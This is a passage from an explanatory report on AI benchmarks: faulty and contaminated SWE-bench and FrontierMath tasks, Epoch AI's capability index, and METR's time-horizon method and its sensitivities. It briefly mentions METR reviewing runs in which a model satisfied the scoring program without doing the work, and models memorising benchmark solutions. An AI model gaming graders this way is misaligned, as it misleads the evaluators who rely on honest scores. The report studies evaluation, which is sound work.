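An MMLU score above 90% probably reflects mostly mastery, if mastery means retrieving and applying textbook knowledge in multiple-choice questions. GPT-6 Astra also scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, but this is only modest support because GPQA has been public since 2023 and models may have seen it too. A difference of a point or so between two leading models on MMLU is too small to interpret, given the test's faulty questions and years of exposure.

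### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task gives the model the code of an open-source Python project and a description of a problem to fix. The model changes the code and gets credit only if the result passes every hidden test. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks from an older set, then kept 500.

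By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

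In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that wasn't in the description. One required a new function to be called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The leading models were already close to that, so the faulty tasks caused much of the apparent slowdown.

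GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included roughly when the developers of Django, a tool for building websites, had added a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not explicitly call for. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months.

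OpenAI then checked for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description and solution, and 15 turns to find out what the model under test had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect of exposure from the scores.

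Prior exposure to solutions and faulty tests both fit this case, and they reinforce each other because having seen a solution helps most when the task description leaves out something the tests require. A model could therefore score higher by remembering those details better, without getting any better at programming.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Within eight months, leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. AI agents working under human supervision identified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers identified 34.1%.

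OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall. If that is right, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes, so faults in a benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent several weeks on a research question and condensed the result into a problem whose answer a program could check. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), the best model scored about 5% at the launch in July 2025. Epoch AI warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

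In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems then in use. It also solved the only problem no AI system had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The scores of 5% and 97.6% don't come from quite the same test. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens because they kept reaching the limit, according to the change log of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. For Tier 4, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and seven removed ones.

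GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version of Tier 4 and, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko, 58.5% on the corrected one. Even if the model had failed all seven of the problems that were removed, their removal would explain only about 6 points of this rise. The rest came from the corrected problems and from chance variation between runs. Some of the failures that had made Tier 4 look so difficult were therefore caused by errors in the test. Scores on the corrected version still rose rapidly, from 58.5% for GPT-5.4 Pro to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

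OpenAI funded FrontierMath, so it is natural to suspect that its models scored well because they had been exposed to the problems. The company could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and exposure would have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

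By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least 12 of the 20 problems that OpenAI couldn't see, assuming that OpenAI's access didn't change with the new version. Even if all seven removed problems were among those 20, 13 would remain, and GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the whole set.

Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives Tier 4 a saturation index of only 0.18, based on the five models in OpenAI's table, which scored between 73.2% and 97.6%. Epoch AI used a different criterion, that AI systems had between them solved every problem at least once. The best model has almost no room left to improve on the test, but the test can still distinguish between the models behind it.

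Mastery fits this case best, if that means finding correct answers to hard problems. A program checks only the final answer, so a model can sometimes reach it without proving anything. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one problem with the help of a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. But Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts.

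FrontierMath Erdős, where GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems, requires more than Tier 4. A model has to prove or disprove a statement that nobody has settled, and write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Writing in Lean can be a large project in itself. One 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines. Success on Tier 4 is therefore poor evidence that a model can prove an unsolved conjecture and formalise the result within the $300 Epoch AI allowed for each problem.

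### The cost of keeping a test useful

Writing new questions is the most direct protection against contamination. The First Proof project asks mathematicians for research problems they have solved but not published. First Proof (2026) reports that in October 2026, thirty experts spent two days grading five systems' solutions to ten problems. The best system solved nine. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36, far less than it cost to assemble the experts who graded the solutions.

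Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calls grading an AI solution "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Someone also has to repeat the grading for every new system. OpenAI's model solved two more problems in October than in the previous round, but each round uses different problems, so the higher score may partly reflect an easier set.

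Unsolved problems have no published solution for a model to memorise, and Lean can check proofs automatically, which leaves little grading to do. Epoch AI's main run on the Erdős problems cost only about $20,000. But once someone publishes a solution, later models could memorise it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, two months after Epoch AI assembled the set. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

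Epoch AI plans to leave out problems that were solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare all models on the rest. That keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining problems will probably be the harder ones. A new model's score on them can't be compared with an old model's score on the full set.

Hidden questions are easier to maintain, but secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. FrontierMath's problems had been in use since late 2024 but were not fully audited until 2026. According to 量子位, Epoch AI began that audit after OpenAI noticed more errors than expected. Someone also has to decide who may see the questions. FrontierMath's were hidden from the public and from OpenAI's rivals, but Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owned the original 300 and could see the problem statements and solutions for all but 50.

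Esposito and Zhang propose publishing how a benchmark works while keeping its questions secret, replacing the questions continually, and putting an independent body in charge. This would let outsiders examine the procedure without giving developers the answers. Outsiders would still have to trust that body to find faulty questions.

Harder questions from experts seem to last longer, but they are expensive. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question's power to separate the best systems is

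d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best systems, and z is the question's exposure, from 0 to 1. The function φ is largest when difficulty and capability match. A question that every leading model can answer therefore contributes little, and so does one that none of them can. If z is 0.5, exposure has removed half of the question's value.

As c rises, designers have to keep writing harder questions, and Esposito and Zhang assume that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last. They also argue that private organisations will spend too little on this work, because the organisations pay the full cost while everyone who relies on the scores benefits.

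If each of FrontierMath's original 50 Tier 4 problems took three weeks to write, the set took nearly three years of expert labour. Fourteen months after the set was released, a model had almost completed it. Checking a test also takes work. The original review of SWE-bench Verified involved more than 5,000 individual assessments and still missed at least 80 faulty tasks.

Setting rules for retiring a test takes far fewer resources. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise, extend or withdraw a benchmark. For example, a designer could promise to retire a benchmark once the top five models are statistically indistinguishable on two successive releases.

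A retirement rule doesn't connect the old scores to the new ones. If models score 95% on the old test and 20% on its replacement, those numbers alone don't show how much harder the replacement is. To estimate that, evaluators have to run some of the same models on both tests and compare their scores.

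## The view that capability fits on a single scale

Evaluators can place every model and every benchmark on one scale by running some of the same models on dozens of benchmarks. The scale continues after individual tests have saturated. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on 41 benchmarks into one score per model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a different measure called the time horizon, which expresses a model's capability as the length of task it can complete.

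Both organisations fit the same S-shaped curve to their results, but Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the pattern of scores on it, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it.

### Item response theory

The curve comes from item response theory, a statistical method that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It places students and questions on one scale and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

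P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here P is the chance that a student answers a question correctly, C is the student's ability, D is the question's difficulty, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. P approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. The slope, a, sets how quickly P changes.

The formula is simpler when written in terms of odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they equal exp(a(C − D)). If a is 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.718. A student whose ability matches the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, a student one unit better has a 73% chance, and a student two units better has an 88% chance.

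Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable. A student who gets hard questions right receives a higher ability estimate than one who gets the same number of easy questions right, and a question counts as hard if able students often miss it. The two estimates depend on each other, but the computer can find both if enough students answer the same questions, because it can then compare each student across several questions and each question across several students.

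### How Epoch AI computes the ECI

The ECI treats models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions:

performance = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Performance is now the score Epoch AI expects a model to get on a benchmark. C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ECI.

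Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 27% on the first and model Y scores 73%. By the formula, X is 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty and Y is 10 points above it, so Y is 20 points more capable than X. On the second benchmark, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 73%, so Z is 20 points more capable than Y. Z is therefore 40 points above X, even though they were not tested on the same benchmark. The second benchmark must be 20 points harder than the first, and the formula predicts that X would score about 5% on it.

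Real data work the same way, with many more links. The table shows part of Epoch AI's data from late 2025. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition problems, and the FrontierMath column covers the tiers below Tier 4.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
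| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (long reasoning) | 139.2 | – | 58% | 3% |
| o3 (high effort) | 144.3 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 has scores on the first two benchmarks, and several later models have scores on both the second and FrontierMath. These overlaps link the three benchmarks, so Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 can have scores on the same scale even though they share no benchmark in the table.

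Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its units. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two values, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points on the ECI is half the gap between those two models. Zero has no special meaning, so a model with a score of 150 isn't 25% more capable than one with a score of 120.

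The slope matters because two benchmarks can be equally difficult on average and still measure quite different ranges. For example, Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, as WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
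| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. Dividing the natural logarithm of 16, which is 2.77, by the slope gives the number of points in the last row. ARC-AGI separates models near its own level more sharply, but WeirdML can distinguish models that are much weaker or stronger. The same increase in capability can therefore raise a model's score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 20 on WeirdML.

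Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each one. It reports the average of a model's capability range as its ECI, with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI sets their scores, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Small gaps between scores mean little. In the late 2025 data, for example, GPT-5 scored 149.6 at high effort, slightly below its score at medium effort.

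The ECI has several weaknesses. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, and acknowledge that it can't fully capture a model's capabilities. Models from different companies do better than predicted on some benchmarks and worse on others. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them so far. Some of the scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper, though Epoch AI runs the index independently.

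Saturation can affect the index as well. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly everything would have no ECI until it had been tested on harder benchmarks, so the index depends on people continuing to write them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An ECI of 150 means little to someone who doesn't know the models. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a human expert takes to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Educational researchers have done something similar for reading tests with the Lexile scale, which connects a reader's ability to the difficulty of texts.

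METR's formula is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

where P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a human needs for it, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is a slope. This is the same curve as before, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. Because it uses logarithms, going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. METR's usual method gives each model its own slope, whereas Epoch AI gives each benchmark one.

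In terms of odds, the formula becomes

P/(1 − P) = (h/t)^b

At an 80% success rate, the odds are 4 to 1. Setting the right-hand side to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/b)

With h = 12 hours and an illustrative b of 0.6, this is about 1.2 hours. The same model would have a 91% chance on a 15-minute task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour one. These numbers are close to METR's March 2026 estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

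Until late 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from one-second questions to projects of more than 20 hours, and a program scores each attempt. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation timed the tasks by hiring professionals with an average of about five years' experience. It usually gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asked them to work as quickly as possible. It then took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For two people who took 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or 2 hours.

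For other tasks, METR had no reliable human times and relied largely on expert estimates, especially for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the suite in January 2026, reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

To test a model, METR uses a small practice set to choose a scaffold and then runs the model about six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. METR finds the values of h and b that best fit the results. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

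| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

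The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others come from *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its tasks and runs, then recalculating the horizon for each sample.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can work unattended. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

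METR timed people on self-contained tasks they had not seen before. It compares these people to new employees or freelance contractors, who would take longer than someone familiar with the project. A model with a two-hour time horizon therefore can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours, and an eight-hour horizon doesn't imply that a model can replace a worker for a day.

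METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem and the next step depends on what the person has already tried.

### How much the numbers depend on the analysis

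Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she didn't take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The upper end of the estimate's interval was more than twelve times the lower end, because the model succeeded on most of the suite, which left few long tasks for finding where it would fail.

In March 2026 METR examined how its own choices affected the results. It had just fixed a calculation error that had made recent models' curves too shallow and so inflated their 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

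The choice of curve also matters. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail these. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which keeps it above 50% for longer tasks. To demonstrate the problem, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Across the reasonable alternatives METR tried, the highest estimate of this model's 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest.

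A few tasks can change the result even more. Roughly 15% of the suite is public, so METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop came from excluding RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had always failed it.

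Exposure to the public tasks could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR noted that the model also did well on other optimisation tasks, and thought its RE-Bench scores were probably legitimate. If so, both horizons are defensible, and the gap between them shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

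Errors in the human times add further uncertainty. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because an overestimate can place a task among the longest. A rough correction for this noise reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks.

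Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, went beyond what the suite could measure. METR added an early version of the model in May 2026 and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so it gave little evidence about where such a model would start to fail.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, the tasks that take people longest might not be the hardest for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests whether they are, using METR's data for 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a statistical model that estimated a separate difficulty for each task from data on which systems had solved which tasks, and allowed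 the relationship between difficulty and human time to be curved.

Across the whole suite, tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI systems, but difficulty barely increased between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

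Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on tasks they had held back better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly identical curves.

They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for.) METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to systems' general ability on its tasks than to their exact time horizons in minutes.

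The ECI and the time horizon also correlate fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the capability scores behind the ECI predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. This is some evidence that both reflect the same improvement, though it is weaker than it looks because developers train their models heavily on programming and mathematics, which could raise both measures without raising other abilities as much.

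### The doubling time

METR's best-known finding is that horizons have doubled at regular intervals. The growth rate is less sensitive to mistakes than the horizons themselves. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time between doublings would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by recalculating the trend with uncertainty about the human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

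METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the trend, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but a typical expert would take 32 hours on the tasks recorded as 16, with the error growing steadily in between. If the horizon appeared to rise from 1 hour to 16 in 20 months, it would seem to have doubled four times, or once every five months. It would actually have risen from 1 hour to 32, which is five doublings, or one every four months.

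The doubling time also depends on the period measured and the tasks used. In its January 2026 update, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of many models.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new-suite figure in the first row still uses old estimates for models released before 2023. In the other two rows, the new tasks make progress look about 20% faster. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out, the two suites share 155 tasks, so their agreement about exponential growth isn't independent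 confirmation.

On both suites, horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than over the whole period, so forecasters who relied on the longer trend underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours.

### The November 2026 update

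On 20 November 2026, METR replaced its nearly exhausted task suite with a larger one, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). It also includes open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which models still did worse than people.

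*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a week means 40 hours, that is at the upper end of the range Cotra gave in January. Horizons were doubling roughly every 110 days, so the exponential trend had continued beyond the range of the old suite.

Strong models still fail at some longer tasks, but it is harder to check how long those tasks take people. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task is expensive, and METR was already estimating the times for most tasks of eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the range they studied. If it flattened, horizons would rise sharply without a matching improvement in the models.

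Kinniment and colleagues introduced an index called the MCI alongside the time horizon. An index that doesn't convert ability into human time can avoid the timing problem, but its unit is less familiar.

### Whether a 50% success rate is too low

Critics say that a 50% horizon exaggerates what a model can usefully do, since few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. The objection has some merit, because in the earlier example, raising the required success rate to 80% cut the horizon from 12 hours to 1.2 hours.

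But a model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If each attempt succeeded independently at the rate METR's curve predicts, this would happen in only about 60% of cases. A user who learns which tasks a model can do may therefore get much better than 50% reliability on those tasks.

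METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizons. This could be because the slope, b, is the same for all models. Under the formula, the 80% horizon would then always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both would double in the same time. When METR compared different curves, giving every model the same slope predicted unseen results best.

Some work needs more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. With h = 12 hours and b = 0.6, the formula would give a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. That estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and on whether a few very short tasks had faults. METR would need many more short tasks to measure it properly. Its horizons can support claims about trends in moderately reliable performance, but they can't show that a model is dependable enough to work without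 checks.

### Whether software tasks represent other work

METR's older tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR agrees that this limits what can be concluded from them. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Models also do worse on messier tasks, and they do worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored with a fixed set of checks.

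In some fields, the time a task takes a human may be the wrong measure. METR found that it was only weakly related to AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos. Other researchers got a similar result in 2026 for a broad range of workplace tasks. A horizon doesn't mean much if a model is about as likely to succeed on a long task as on a short one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap probably comes from converting one index into another and from the sensitivity of 80% horizons to the choice of curve. But METR's alternative curves changed Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by only about a factor of two, so the choice of curve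 alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

If the gap stayed constant, horizons on real work would still double as quickly as horizons on METR's tasks. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. The doubling time is therefore well supported for the kind of task METR tests, but it shouldn't be assumed for other kinds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. That speed-up shouldn't be assumed for other fields either.

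### Whether capability has a unit

A more basic objection is that test results only rank models, so "twice as capable" has no meaning. IQ scores have the same problem. Psychologists scale them to form a bell curve, so a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130.

The mathematics of item response theory supports this objection. Suppose three successive models have ECI scores of 130, 140 and 150, and every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. Someone could replace each score C with a "strength", S = exp(0.1(C − 130)), and convert each benchmark's difficulty D into a number T in the same way. The formula for expected performance then becomes

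performance = S/(S + T)

The new scale gives the same predictions as the original, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. But the models' strengths are now 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the two improvements, which were equal on the original scale, are no longer equal, and the second is 2.7 times as large as the first.

Ten extra ECI points always multiply a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, which is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8 on ARC-AGI. Defenders of the index can argue that this gives its intervals a useful meaning for scores, but it doesn't make ten points the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

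The time horizon has a real unit, since two hours is twice as long as one, but the unit measures the length of tasks rather than the capability of models. If a model's horizon doubles, it can complete longer tasks, though it doesn't follow that the model is twice as capable. In Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, for example, a tenfold increase in horizon required little improvement in capability.

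This problem affects claims about acceleration. METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes this as twice the progress on the ECI. The factor of two compares progress on different parts of the scale, so it requires an ECI point to represent the same gain in capability on both. On the strength scale, even a steady rise in ECI would look like an acceleration.

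A claim that the pace of progress changed suddenly is easier to defend. Suppose a graph of ECI over time bends sharply in one month and becomes twice as steep. Any smooth rescaling stretches the graph by nearly the same amount just before and just after the bend, so the slope would still double there. The choice of scale affects only comparisons between distant parts of the graph. In practice, new models arrive too rarely, and their scores are too uncertain, to measure the slope within a month or two of a bend.

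Some claims about speed need only a ranking. If one company's best model reaches a given ECI score in June and a rival's best model first reaches that score in December, the rival is six months behind on that index. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves this gap at six months.

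## The view that capability is a profile of abilities

If capability fits on a single scale, the more capable of two test-takers should do better on every benchmark. The formula behind the ECI implies this, because a higher capability always gives a higher expected score. Results from people and language models have often contradicted it. Most people solve ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles almost perfectly, but skilled people without training in the subject score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. Many models have scored below people on ARC-AGI and above them on GPQA Diamond, and a single capability scale can't account for both results.

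Some researchers give each system a profile, with a separate level for each ability. An employer who sees only a total score could miss that a system excels at mathematics but can't remember what a customer asked for last week. Supporters disagree about which abilities to include, and critics doubt that the abilities are separate.

### Rating questions and systems on the same scales

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use 18 scales to rate what each test question demands. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday customs to mathematics. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate percentage measures how hard the answer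 is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". A written guide describes each level and gives three example questions for it. In one classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest in a 2025 preprint that this test might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

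GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these, five people rated a sample of the questions and then settled on consensus ratings. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus, on an index where researchers usually count 0.7 as good.

Fifteen language models then answered all the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions at each level and leave out any that demand more on another scale, so that failures are less likely to have an unrelated cause. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and define the ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

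Suppose a model solves 95% of the questions at level 1, 85% at level 2, 65% at level 3, 35% at level 4 and 15% at level 5. Its success rate falls to 50% at about level 3.5, so its ability is 3.5. As in Burden's maze example, adding many hard questions would lower the model's average score but not its ability. The ability score also depends only on the model's own answers, whereas an ECI score can shift when Epoch AI adds other models and benchmarks.

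Abilities and demands share the same scales, so they can be compared directly. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. The table compares its results on four benchmarks that supposedly all test reasoning.

| Benchmark | Typical demands | The model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
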